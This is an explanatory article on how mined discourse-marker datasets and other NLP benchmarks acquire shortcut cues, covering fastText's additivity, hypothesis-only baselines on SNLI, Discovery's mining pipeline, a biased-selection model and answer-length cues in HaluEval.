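# Filtering shortcut-solvable examples from mined training data, and what shallow predictability says about a cue

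## Mined pairs, shallow classifiers and shortcuts

Programs that classify text usually learn from examples labelled with the correct answer. People write most of those labels by hand, which is slow and expensive. A mined pair gets its label automatically. A program searches existing text for a surface pattern, copies out two neighbouring pieces of text wherever the pattern occurs, and uses part of the pattern as the label.

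A discourse marker is a word or phrase, such as "but", "therefore" or "sadly", that signals how a sentence relates to the one before it. *DiscSense* (2020) puts the number of such markers in the hundreds. *Mining Discourse Markers for Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning* (Sileo, Van De Cruys and colleagues, 2019) explains its method with the sentences "I live in Paris. But I'm often abroad." The method removes the marker from the second sentence and keeps it as the label. A model then receives "I live in Paris" and "I'm often abroad" and has to guess which marker the writer used. The model is meant to use the meaning of both sentences, since being often abroad is unexpected for someone who lives in Paris.

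Researchers mine pairs because mining yields far more examples than hand annotation. The largest hand-annotated English corpus of discourse relations, the Penn Discourse Treebank, has a few tens of thousands of examples. *DisSent* (Nie, Bennett and Goodman, 2017) used a grammatical parser, without annotators, to extract 4.7 million pairs for 15 markers from a collection of unpublished novels, and Sileo and colleagues later built their Discovery dataset from web text. In effect, the original writers labeled the pairs when they chose their markers. These labels are noisy because several markers often fit the same gap. For example, "then", "so" or "but" could join "Bob saw Alice was at the party" and "he went home", and the choice changes what a reader infers about Bob. So no model can score 100%, however well it understands the sentences.

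Models are trained to guess the marker mainly to obtain a sentence representation, the vector of numbers into which a trained model turns a sentence. In Sileo and colleagues' set-up, an encoder (the part of the model that reads a sentence) produces 4,096 numbers for each of the two sentences. A classifier combines the two vectors and predicts the marker, and training adjusts the encoder and the classifier together. Sileo and colleagues then discard the marker classifier, freeze the encoder, and feed its vectors to small new classifiers for other tasks, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones or spotting paraphrases. The vectors' success at those tasks is called transfer. Marker prediction is meant to make the encoder capture meaning in the vectors, but it may do this less than it appears to if there is an easier way to guess the marker.

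### What a shallow classifier can compute

A shallow classifier is a model of low capacity. The most important one here is fastText, which Joulin, Grave and colleagues developed at Facebook and described in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016). It looks up a vector for each word, averages the vectors, and multiplies the average by a matrix to get one score per label. It predicts the label with the highest score. Users can also give short word sequences their own vectors, so that "not good" has a different vector from "not" and "good". Joulin and colleagues trained fastText on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and its accuracy was often close to that of the deep networks of the day.

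Besides being cheap, fastText is simple enough that one can say exactly what lies beyond it. Write *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ for the vectors of the *n* words in a text and *B* for the matrix. The scores are

*z* = *B* · (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n* = (*Bx*₁ + … + *Bx*ₙ)/*n*.

Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, conclude from the second form that a trained fastText model is equivalent to a dictionary. Each *Bx*ᵢ is a fixed list of numbers, one per label, that gives how strongly a word counts towards each label. The model classifies a text by averaging the entries for its words. The word "abroad" therefore counts towards "but" by the same amount whatever sentence came before it.

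When the text is a pair of sentences, the classifier scores each label by adding a total from the first sentence's words to a total from the second's, then dividing by the length of the text. Zolotov and Kung prove that multiplying a text's vector by a positive number never changes which label scores highest, so this division doesn't affect the prediction, even though the length depends on both sentences. As long as no word sequence spans the two sentences, the predicted label depends only on a sum of the form *g*(first sentence) + *h*(second sentence). Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call such functions additive and all others interactive. Their definition was meant for images and captions, but it also applies directly to pairs of sentences.

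A small invented task shows what additivity rules out. Suppose every sentence is either positive or negative in tone, and the writer uses "but" when the two tones differ and "moreover" when they agree. Let *D* be the classifier's score for "but" minus its score for "moreover", so the classifier answers "but" when *D* is above zero. An additive classifier computes *D* from only four numbers, *a*₊ and *a*₋ for a positive or negative first sentence and *b*₊ and *b*₋ for the second.

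| First sentence | Second sentence | Correct marker | Requirement on *D* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| positive | negative | but | *a*₊ + *b*₋ > 0 |
| negative | positive | but | *a*₋ + *b*₊ > 0 |
| positive | positive | moreover | *a*₊ + *b*₊ < 0 |
| negative | negative | moreover | *a*₋ + *b*₋ < 0 |

Adding the first two requirements gives *a*₊ + *a*₋ + *b*₊ + *b*₋ > 0, and adding the last two gives the same sum below zero. These contradict each other, so no choice of numbers gets all four cases right. Some choices get three right, but ordinary training will not find them if the four cases are equally common, because neither tone alone correlates with the marker and the usual logistic loss is lowest when all four numbers are zero. A model that can multiply the two tones together can get all four right. Nie and colleagues expected an interaction of this kind to be necessary, so they included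 the product of the two sentence vectors in their marker classifier.

Additive classifiers can handle some tasks where the pairing matters, such as answering yes only if both sentences are negative. Hessel and Lee count 16 possible yes/no functions of two yes/no inputs, and additive models can fit all but two of them: "the inputs differ" and "the inputs agree". Additive models can fit a smaller share of functions as the inputs grow. With three yes/no features on each side, Hessel and Lee sampled over five million random logical functions and found none that an additive model could fit.

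Real datasets often require much less. On six of seven image-and-text tasks, Hessel and Lee could remove all interaction between image and text from their best model's predictions with essentially no loss of accuracy. The pairs mined by Nie and colleagues show a partly similar pattern. A model using counts of words and short word sequences chose the right marker out of 15 in 51.8% of cases, compared with about 22% for always answering "but". BERT, a large pretrained language model, reached 77.5% after further training on the same task. Simple word statistics therefore account for more than half of BERT's improvement over 22%, though the rest may come from relations between the sentences.

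### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is any feature of the input that has a statistical association with the label in a dataset. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) measures cues in a task where a model receives a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate statements, and must pick the statement that links the reason to the claim. A word's coverage is the share of all examples in which it appears in one candidate but not the other. Its productivity is the share of those examples in which the candidate containing it is correct. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity was 61%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is a modest advantage, but a classifier can combine many such words.

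A cue is a property of a dataset. It is spurious, roughly, if its association with the label does not reflect what the task should test, though researchers disagree about how to make that precise. A shortcut is a model's decision rule that uses cues to score well on a dataset without doing the intended task.

Accuracy on more data of the same kind cannot reveal a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions,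 because it had learned to judge by position. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the right answer, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution depends on the observer.

Niven and Kao found an equivalent in text. BERT's best run on the argument task scored 77%, three points below untrained people. They then built a test set in which each example also appears with its claim negated and the correct answer swapped, so every word in the candidate answers, including "not", appears equally often in correct and incorrect ones. BERT's best score on this set dropped to 53%.

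### Partial-input tests and the SNLI result

That fix relied on an unusual feature of the task's design. A more general check is the partial-input test, which trains or runs a model on only part of the input to see whether it can still predict the label. When Niven and Kao gave BERT the two candidate statements without the claim or the reason, leaving no argument to complete, its best run still scored 71%.

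The best-known use of the test is in natural language inference, the task of deciding what the truth of one sentence (the premise) implies about the truth of another (the hypothesis). The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be either.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). It has 570,152 pairs, 550,152 of them for training. The premises are nearly all photo captions. About 2,500 crowd workers read the captions, without the photos, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In the instructions' example, the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" is paired with "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running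 to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). SNLI pairs are therefore not mined, because workers wrote the hypotheses to fit given labels.

In 2018 Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a fastText classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35% for that baseline. The cues for contradiction included "nobody", "no" and "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity a caption might describe. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment. Both of these words occur in the worked example, which Gururangan and colleagues suspect primed the workers.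 Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, reached only 71.6% from the hypothesis alone with RoBERTa-large, a much stronger model and a successor to BERT, so a bag of words and word pairs already recovers most of what a large model can find in the hypothesis. The test is still in use, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds its hypothesis-only model on ELECTRA, another pretrained model.

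Mined pairs may contain shortcuts even though crowd workers didn't write them. Poliak and colleagues found that a model given only the hypothesis beat guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets, including one that other researchers had generated automatically from existing annotations with minimal human involvement. On that dataset the model scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for the most common label and 80.6% for the best published system that used both sentences.

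A high partial-input score shows that a dataset contains predictive cues, but not whether a model given the whole input relies on them. Gururangan and colleagues tested three strong inference models on only the SNLI pairs that fastText had got wrong. The best model scored 72.7%, down from 86.5% on the full test set. The drop suggests that it relied on the cues, but 72.7% is far above chance, and a model using only the cues should have done badly on pairs where they mislead. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments that edit the context, and treats high partial-input scores as warning signs.

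A low score from a hypothesis-only model does not guarantee that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a modified version of SNLI in which every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset, but a model that receives both texts can get the answer from the premise alone.

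A common response to results like the one on SNLI is to run a shallow classifier over the training data and delete the examples it gets right. Whether that is wise depends on three questions. First, when a shallow classifier can predict a label, does that show the cue it used is spurious, or could the cue be part of what a word like "but" means? Second, how does the deletion affect the representations of a model trained on the remaining examples, and its accuracy on other kinds of data? Third, which shortcuts survive the deletion, and how could anyone detect them?

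## How a search pattern writes cues into the pairs it collects

The cues in SNLI came from the habits of crowd workers. Nobody writes text for a mined pair, so its cues come from the source text and from the procedure that selects pairs from it. The Discovery dataset is a good example because Sileo and colleagues give numbers for each step.

### The Discovery pipeline

Sileo and colleagues started from 8.5 billion pairs of consecutive sentences in Depcc, a collection of English web pages. The choice of source already determines which writers and subjects each marker's examples come from. If people mostly write "preferably" in recipes and job advertisements, for example, words about ovens and qualifications become cues for it.

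The filters kept the 53% of pairs that had 3 to 32 words, balanced brackets and quotation marks, mostly lower-case text, and a better than 75% chance of being English according to an automatic language identifier. These filters don't depend on the marker, so they don't directly tie any feature to a label, but they can change an existing association. If writers use a marker mainly between long sentences, the word limit discards its typical uses and keeps the short ones, which may have a different vocabulary.

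The search rule then required the second sentence to open with a single word followed by a comma, and a part-of-speech tagger (a program that predicts whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) had to classify that word as an adverb or a conjunction. That word became the label. Some earlier projects had searched for a fixed list of markers, but Sileo and colleagues wanted to discover new ones, so they accepted any word that met these conditions.

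Requiring a comma after the opening word keeps "However, he left" and excludes "However hard he tried", and it makes the remaining words more likely to form a grammatical sentence. But the rule checks only the form of the text, so it cannot establish that the opening word relates the two sentences. The tagger also made mistakes. It tagged "lovely" as an adverb because of its ending and never tagged "besides" as one. The rule found 31 of the 42 single-word markers in the Penn Discourse Treebank that precede a comma, and the researchers added the treebank markers it had missed. About 170 million pairs, 3.77% of those left after the filters, contained a candidate marker.

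The search found 243 candidate markers. In the last step, Sileo and colleagues controlled frequency by dropping markers with fewer than 10,000 pairs and keeping at most 200,000 pairs per marker. This left 19 million pairs.

The cap stops a model from scoring well by always naming a common marker, but it also strengthens the cues for rare ones. For example, a word might occur in 5% of the pairs for a rare marker and 0.5% of the pairs for a common marker that has 100 times as many pairs. Before the cap, the common marker accounts for about 91% of the pairs that contain the word, so a classifier that sees the word should still answer with the common marker. If the cap makes the two markers equally frequent, the rare marker accounts for about 91% instead, and a word that was nearly useless for finding it becomes a strong cue, even though the sentences haven't changed.

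### Non-markers, neighbouring words and habits of use

Some cues arise because the rule matches words that aren't discourse markers. Sileo and colleagues give the example "It's cold." followed by "Very, very cold." The rule makes "very" the label and leaves "very cold" as the second sentence, so the label still appears in the text. They expected shallow models to predict such cases easily, and the two candidates that fastText predicted most reliably were indeed "very" and "this", neither of which is a discourse marker.

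Other cues are in the neighbouring sentence, even when the marker is genuine. "Thirdly" is very likely to follow a sentence that contains "secondly". Deleting "thirdly" removes the label from the second sentence but leaves "secondly" in the first. Even an additive classifier can use that word to predict the label without modelling the points being numbered. A partial-input test on the second sentence alone would miss this cue.

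The remaining kind of cue comes from how people use markers. Writers put "unfortunately" in front of bad news, which has its own vocabulary. The best evidence is in *DiscSense*, which trained BERT on Discovery pairs and then used it to predict markers for sentences from other datasets, whose categories were already known. For a set of product reviews, the model received one review sentence, with a placeholder in place of the preceding sentence. It predicted "unfortunately" 66 times, and all 66 sentences were negative, though only 21.8% of the set was. On a sarcasm dataset, 71.2% of the texts for which it predicted "seriously" were sarcastic, against 26.7% overall. When it predicted "previously", 36.4% of the examples had a time-order relation, against 2.4% overall.

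These figures measure BERT's predictions rather than web writers' usage, and BERT had learned a good deal about English before it saw a mined pair. Still, the review result shows that a single sentence, with no context, can be enough to suggest a marker. The link between "unfortunately" and bad news also seems unlikely to be an accident of the search. A better rule would have removed "Very, very cold." and kept this link.

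### How often fastText guessed the marker

To measure how well the cues together predicted the markers, Sileo and colleagues divided the pairs into five parts and had fastText predict the markers in each part after training on the other four. Every prediction was therefore held-out, meaning the classifier had not trained on that example. The classifier could use single words and sequences of two or three words.

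| Method | Correct markers |
| --- | --- |
| Always naming the most common marker | 1.2% |
| fastText, second sentence only | 18.6% |
| fastText, both sentences | 21.9% |

A classifier given only the second sentence is about fifteen times as accurate as the baseline. The ratio is that high partly because the cap limits any one marker to about 1% of the data, which makes the baseline tiny. The accuracy is still impressive, because people are bad at this task too. On a separate set of Wikipedia pairs with 20 possible markers, *DiscSense* reports 23.1% accuracy for human raters, where guessing would give 5%. The classifier, which averages word vectors, comes surprisingly close to that figure while choosing among far more markers, though the comparison is loose because the texts and markers differ.

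Adding the first sentence gains only 3.3 points. Sileo and colleagues gave fastText separate vectors for the words of each sentence, so it could tell that "secondly" came from the first sentence, but it could only add up the words' contributions. They suspected that even the 3.3 points came from cues within the individual sentences. A further test, in which they swapped second sentences among pairs with the same marker, supported this.

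The overall accuracy doesn't show where the cues come from. The 21.9% of pairs that fastText guessed correctly could be mostly junk like "Very, very cold." or mostly examples of legitimate habits of use. fastText guessed wrong on the other 78.1%, sometimes because several markers would have fit and sometimes, presumably, because the right answer depends on how the sentences relate.

### Earlier mined pairs

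Researchers had been mining discourse relations for well over a decade by then, and they knew early on that a search pattern could leak into its own labels. In 2002 Marcu and Echihabi, in *An Unsupervised Approach to Recognizing Discourse Relations*, set out to recognise relations such as contrast even where the writer had used no marker. They collected training pairs from about 41 million sentences with patterns like these:

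| Label | One of the patterns | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast | the second sentence opens with "But" | 3,881,588 |
| Cause, explanation or evidence | a sentence divides at "because" | 889,946 |
| Condition | a sentence opens with "If" and divides at the comma | 1,203,813 |
| Elaboration | a clause runs from "which" to the next comma | 1,836,227 |
| No relation, same text | two sentences more than three sentences apart | 1,000,000 |
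| No relation, different texts | two sentences from different documents | 1,000,000 |

The labels were fairly good. In a hand-annotated corpus, 89 of the 106 sentences that opened with "But" really did contrast with the sentence before. For classification Marcu and Echihabi used pairs of words, one from each piece of text. They reasoned that "good" in the first and "fails" in the second should point to contrast, whatever else the sentences contain. Their classifier, a type known as naive Bayes, gives each relation *r* the score

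log *P*(*r*) + Σ log *P*(*w*₁, *w*₂ | *r*),

where the sum runs over every combination of a word *w*₁ from the first text and a word *w*₂ from the second, and picks the relation with the highest score. This model is simple, but it isn't additive in the way fastText is, because "good" and "fails" together can carry a weight that neither has alone. It is still open to single-word cues. If "not" is common in the second half of contrast pairs, then every combination that includes "not" pushes the score towards contrast, regardless of the first word.

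Marcu and Echihabi deleted the markers before training. They explained that otherwise the classifier would learn that "if" and "then" indicate a condition, and would only be distinguishing their extraction patterns. With all six labels, the classifier scored 49.7%, where guessing gives 16.7%. On balanced tests between two labels, where guessing gives 50%, it scored between 64% and 93%. The 93% was for telling causes and explanations from elaborations. Deleting the marker may not have been enough there, because a classifier could use how the remaining clause begins without learning anything about explanation. A clause that has lost its "which" often begins with a verb ("was built in 1984"), while one that has lost its "because" usually begins with a subject.

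Their results on text they had not mined were much weaker. In one test, they trained the classifier with the markers left in and ran it on a hand-annotated corpus with 238 contrasts and 1,761 elaborations. Its accuracy over all the pairs was 64%, while always answering "elaboration" would have scored 88%. It did recognise 123 of the 177 contrasts that had no marker.

Sporleder and Lascarides (2008), in *Using automatically labelled examples to classify rhetorical relations*, tested whether training on mined pairs carries over to relations without a marker. Sporleder's companion paper, *Manually vs. Automatically Labelled Data in Discourse Relation Classification* (2007), gives the details. Sporleder and Lascarides mined about 72,000 pairs, in roughly equal numbers, for five relations (contrast, result, explanation, summary and continuation). They also hand-labelled 1,051 pairs in which the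 writer had used no unambiguous marker. One classifier was a new version of Marcu and Echihabi's word-pair model, and the other combined 41 linguistic features, such as length, tense and parts of speech.

On held-back mined pairs, the feature-based classifier scored 61% and the word-pair model 42%. On the hand-labelled pairs, both fell to around 26%, compared with 20% for random choice. Training the feature-based classifier on just 500 hand-labelled pairs gave 40%, and fewer than 140 were enough to match its accuracy after training on all 72,000 mined pairs. Bad labels probably don't explain the drop, since a manual check found extraction errors in only 2% of a sample. Because two very different classifiers fell to the same level, Sporleder and Lascarides concluded that the problem was in the data.

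One of the cues responsible is whether the two parts of a pair are separate sentences. The search created this cue by collecting only continuations that had a marker. Those markers nearly always connect separate sentences, so the mined continuation pairs nearly always consisted of separate sentences, and the feature-based classifier learned to predict continuation only for such pairs. Without a marker, continuation often occurs between two clauses of the same sentence, and the classifier did badly on those pairs.

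Removing a marker can also change what the remaining text conveys, so cues are not the whole explanation. *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?* (Liu, Wan and Strube, 2024) discusses an example in which a bank's stock plummeted and "then" its management recommended suspending dividend payments. The relation is temporal with "then", but a reader tends to see cause and effect without it. When two trained students annotated 100 such examples with the markers removed, 37 received a different relation from the original. Some of these changes may be ordinary disagreement between annotators, since the two students did not always agree with each other. But a classifier showed a similar pattern on the whole corpus. Its prediction changed with the presence of the marker in about 30% of pairs where the writer had used one, compared with only about 5% of pairs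 where the original had none and annotators had supplied one.

If a pair's relation depended on the deleted word, the pair no longer contains that relation, and a model can reduce its training error on that pair only by using cues. Discovery probably suffers less from this than most mined datasets, because it consists of whole sentences and most of its markers are adverbs. Liu and colleagues found the shift to be more severe for conjunctions than for adverbs, and within sentences than between them.

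Nie and colleagues tried to improve the search with grammar. For each of their 15 markers, they specified how a parser should connect it to the two statements, and they rejected any match without that structure. This excludes "that's so cool!" from the pairs for "so", and it finds both halves of "Because it was cold outside, I wore a jacket", where the marker comes first. They also dropped pairs in which either half had fewer than 5 or more than 50 words, or one half was over five times as long as the other. When a marker refers to a sentence earlier than the previous one, which they put at 9% of cases, the method still wrongly takes the previous one.

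Careful patterns of this kind keep out most non-markers, but they can do little about cues that come from how people use the markers. One of the pairs they collected is "I'll tell you about it" and "You give me your number", labeled "if". English conditionals often put one half in the future tense and the other in the present, so tense is a cue here, and no parser could remove it without removing the conditional. Shallow methods still predicted the marker well. Counts of words and short sequences scored 51.8% and averaged word vectors alone scored 41.8%, compared with 67.5% for the trained sentence encoder, which reads words in order.

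### A model of biased selection

All these searches keep some text and discard the rest. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) use a small mathematical model to show how selection affects a cue. They imagine a fair source in which a feature, such as the word "amazing" in a film review, is equally common under two labels. (They argue that every simple feature should be like this in a test of language understanding, which is much more contentious.) A person builds a dataset by drawing examples from this source. Whenever an example has both the feature and the "wrong" label, here negative, the person rejects it with probability *r* and draws again.

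Let *f* be the share of examples in the source that contain "amazing". A single draw produces a positive review with the word with probability *f*/2, and the person always keeps it. It produces a negative review with the word, also with probability *f*/2, and the person keeps that with probability 1 − *r*. A rejection just leads to another draw from the same source, so it has no effect on the ratio between the two kinds of review that end up in the dataset. Among the reviews with the word, the positive share is therefore

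*P*(positive | "amazing") = (*f*/2) / (*f*/2 + (1 − *r*)·*f*/2) = 1/(2 − *r*).

With *r* = 0 this is 0.5, as in the source, and it approaches 1 as *r* approaches 1. For *r* = 0.5 it is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Out of 1,000 reviews with the word, the person keeps all 500 positive ones and 250 of the negative ones, so 500/750, or two thirds, of the kept reviews are positive. The frequency *f* cancels out, so the distortion is the same for rare and common words.

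Collecting more data does not correct this skew. If the dataset contains *n* examples with the word, the observed positive share varies around 1/(2 − *r*) with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*) / ((2 − *r*)√*n*). For *r* = 0.5, the standard deviation falls from 0.047 with 100 examples to 0.0047 with 10,000, but the share converges to 0.67 rather than 0.5.

More data even makes things worse in one respect, because weak biases become easier to detect and learn. With *r* = 0.02, the positive share is 0.505, which is too close to 0.5 to notice in a few hundred examples. With about 88,000 examples containing the word, it lies three standard errors from 0.5. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found many more words with a statistically detectable association with a label in the full training set than in a random 24% of the data. Mined datasets are especially exposed to this effect because their main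 attraction is their size.

Gardner and colleagues built the model for human bias, including the effect of instructions that make workers think of certain words. They present it only as a rough description of the outcome, not as a theory of how people think. The model fits a search pattern well when the search itself rejects examples. The continuation pairs are the clearest case, because the search discarded almost every continuation within a single sentence, so *r* was close to 1 for that combination of feature and label.

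The model fits less well when the association existed before the search. Web writers already put "secondly" before "thirdly" and "unfortunately" before complaints, so a search that kept every example would reproduce both associations. One can make such cases fit by treating the writers' own choices as the rejection step, and Gardner and colleagues do count the distribution of words in source material as a form of bias. But the fair source is then a hypothetical body of English in which people are no more likely to say "unfortunately" about bad news than about good.

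Discovery also has many labels, whereas the model has two. If the same argument is extended to *K* equally common labels, with all the wrong ones rejected at the same rate *r*, the favoured label's share is 1/(1 + (*K* − 1)(1 − *r*)). With 243 labels and *r* = 0.5, that share only rises from 0.41% to 0.82%. For one feature to determine the marker almost by itself, as "secondly" does for "thirdly", *r* would have to be very close to 1. Regardless of the number of labels or the value of *r*, more pairs from the same search will reproduce whatever association the source and the search together produce.

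### Answer length in HaluEval

Newer datasets often use text generated by a language model, and the generation procedure can introduce cues in the same way. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built *HaluEval*, a large test of whether language models can recognise hallucinations, meaning statements that conflict with a source or cannot be verified by known facts. They produced the hallucinated samples by automatically generating and filtering candidates. The question-answering part pairs these hallucinated answers with correct ones.

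Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A system can do very well by labeling any answer longer than a short phrase as hallucinated. A linear classifier given six surface features of the answer, including length, negation and hedging, but not the question, separated hallucinated from correct answers with an AUC of 0.973.

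AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.1, only one of the four comparisons is wrong (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Namjoo and colleagues prefer AUC to accuracy for comparing datasets because it doesn't reward a classifier for always naming the more common label.

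*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) is credited with first documenting the length difference in HaluEval, but it is mainly about a related problem that arises when an automatic rule labels a model's answers as right or wrong. The usual rule computes ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and counts the answer as a hallucination if the score is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model gives a correct eight-word sentence that includes "Paris". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its eight words matches, so the combined score is 0.22 and the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination because it is long. In a sample of 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed, human annotators agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels. Detectors that used only answer length could rival much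 more elaborate methods.

Such cues also spread when one dataset borrows from another. HaluBench, a later hallucination benchmark, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples word for word from HaluEval's question-answering part, along with their labels. On those examples, Namjoo and colleagues' six features reach an AUC of 0.971.

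## Whether shallow predictability shows that a cue is spurious

Answer length in HaluEval is easy to identify as a spurious cue, because shortening a false answer would not make it true. The link between "unfortunately" and bad news is harder to judge. A shallow classifier can exploit either cue, so its success may not show whether the cue is an accident of data collection or reflects how people use words. Sileo and colleagues started from a hypothesis under which the classifier's success would show this.

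### The hypothesis about real markers

To discard the candidates that were not discourse markers, Sileo and colleagues proposed that shallow lexical features cannot predict a real one. Any candidate that fastText predicted well would then be an impostor like "very". The argument needs three premises:

1. A discourse marker expresses a relation, and the relation lies in the combination of the two sentences.
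2. fastText adds up the contributions of separate words, so it cannot read the combination.
3. Nothing except the relation would give a real marker away.

The relation marked by "therefore" lies in the combination of two sentences, since no sentence is a consequence on its own. This is much less true of "sadly", which expresses the writer's attitude to the sentence it opens. Sileo and colleagues describe markers as noisy labels for several tasks: "therefore" for entailment, "sadly" for sentiment, and "personally" for subjectivity, meaning whether a sentence gives an opinion or a fact. Sentiment and subjectivity are properties of a single sentence. A classifier that predicts "sadly" from words such as "died" is detecting sentiment, which is what this label is supposed to train it to do.

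The claim that fastText cannot read the combination is sound. When Sileo and colleagues shuffled the second sentences among pairs with the same marker, which destroys any relation within a pair, fastText's accuracy rose from 21.9% to 24.8%. A likely reason is that shuffling makes the two sentences independent once the marker *c* is known, so that

log *P*(*c* | *s*₁, *s*₂) = log *P*(*c*) + log *P*(*s*₁ | *c*) + log *P*(*s*₂ | *c*) + a constant that is the same for every marker.

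The right score is then a sum of one term per sentence, which is the form an additive classifier computes. In an original pair, both sentences usually concern the same subject, so the second partly repeats the evidence in the first, whereas after the swap it adds new evidence.

But a classifier that cannot detect the relation between two sentences may still predict it from features of each sentence taken separately. In the invented task with "but" for differing tones and "moreover" for matching ones, suppose that 40% of pairs go from positive to negative, 10% go from negative to positive, 25% are positive throughout, and 25% are negative throughout. A classifier that answers "but" only when the first sentence is positive and the second is negative will be right 90% of the time. This classifier is additive, since it only needs to add a score from each sentence and apply a threshold. "But"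 still marks differing tones, and it has become predictable because writers mostly use it when going from positive to negative.

Real markers in the data can also be guessed from something other than the relation. Sileo and colleagues found numerous legitimate markers that were easy to guess, such as "thirdly" after "secondly". They used fastText's predictions to remove individual pairs in an optional version of the dataset.

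### Scores for individual markers

Sileo and colleagues list the five candidates that fastText predicted best and the five it predicted worst. They score each candidate by the share of its own pairs that fastText assigned to it.

| Candidate | Pairs guessed correctly |
| --- | --- |
| very | 90.7% |
| this | 72.7% |
| preferably | 71.9% |
| afterward | 71.1% |
| defensively | 65.5% |
| supposedly | 0.1% |
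| evidently, frequently, meantime, truthfully | 0.0% each |

The top two match the hypothesis. Many of the pairs for "this" probably came from sentences like "This, of course, was a mistake", which lose their subject when the label is removed and are easy to recognise.

"Preferably" scores less than a point below "this", but it looks legitimate because it refines a request, as in "Bring a coat. Preferably, a waterproof one." The next candidate, "afterward", plainly relates two events in time. "Defensively" is more doubtful. It probably comes mostly from sports reports, where it introduces a topic, and sporting vocabulary would make it easy to predict. Sileo and colleagues describe all five as unlikely to be interesting discourse cues, but no cut-off on the score would discard "this" and safely keep "preferably" and "afterward".

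The score for "afterward" may also reflect how its examples were collected. Sileo and colleagues list it without the comma that follows the other nine candidates, which suggests that it was one of the treebank markers they added by hand and that its pairs came from a slightly different pattern. If so, its sentences could differ in form from those for the other candidates, and fastText would detect the difference.

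The zeros at the bottom are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a sentence has a 3% chance of having followed "frequently" and a 4% chance of having followed "often". With 243 labels, 3% is about seven times the chance under a uniform guess, so the words in the sentence are quite informative about "frequently". But fastText predicts only the most likely label, here "often". If "often" always ranks higher, "frequently" scores 0.0% however informative the words are.

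Unequal frequencies make this worse. Even after the cap, a common marker could have 20 times as many pairs as a rare near-synonym, and the words would then have to favour the rare one by more than 20 to 1 before fastText predicted it. A high score for "very" can also mislead. It doesn't count the pairs for other markers that fastText wrongly assigned to "very", so a classifier that predicted "very" too often would also score well.

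These scores are useful for deciding which candidates a person should look at first, but someone had to examine the pairs to establish that "very" was a spurious cue.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

The question is difficult partly because researchers don't agree on what makes a cue spurious. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found three definitions in use. Some researchers mean a correlation that exists for no apparent reason, like the one between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI. Others mean one that doesn't carry over to new contexts. Gardner and colleagues count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, at least in a task meant to test language understanding.

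"Unfortunately" is linked to bad news for an obvious reason, so the cue is not spurious under the first definition. It is probably not spurious under the second either, since people complain in similar words on most websites, but it is spurious under the third.

Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means *P*(*y* | *xᵢ*) = 0.5 for every feature *xᵢ*. They defend the requirement with the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. A competent reader knows that the word can be negated, sarcastic or part of a metaphor, and wouldn't judge a review by it alone. The correlation between "amazing" and praise is real, but they think it reflects word frequencies in reviews more than the ability to understand a review. They accept that a system built only to sort reviews should use the correlation,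 but they consider it misleading if the goal is to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

Gardner and colleagues also have some evidence that models lean on such correlations even when these are mild. They gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time as its entire input. The words most strongly associated with a class raised its predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least associated words did, depending on the class. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they point out, so the effect in real sentences may differ.

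By this definition, any success by a classifier over single words means that the dataset has spurious cues. For Discovery to have none, every word would have to be equally common with all the markers. "Secondly" would have to come before "sadly" as often as before "thirdly". A dataset like that would be a strange sample of English, and it isn't clear what a model would learn about "thirdly" from it.

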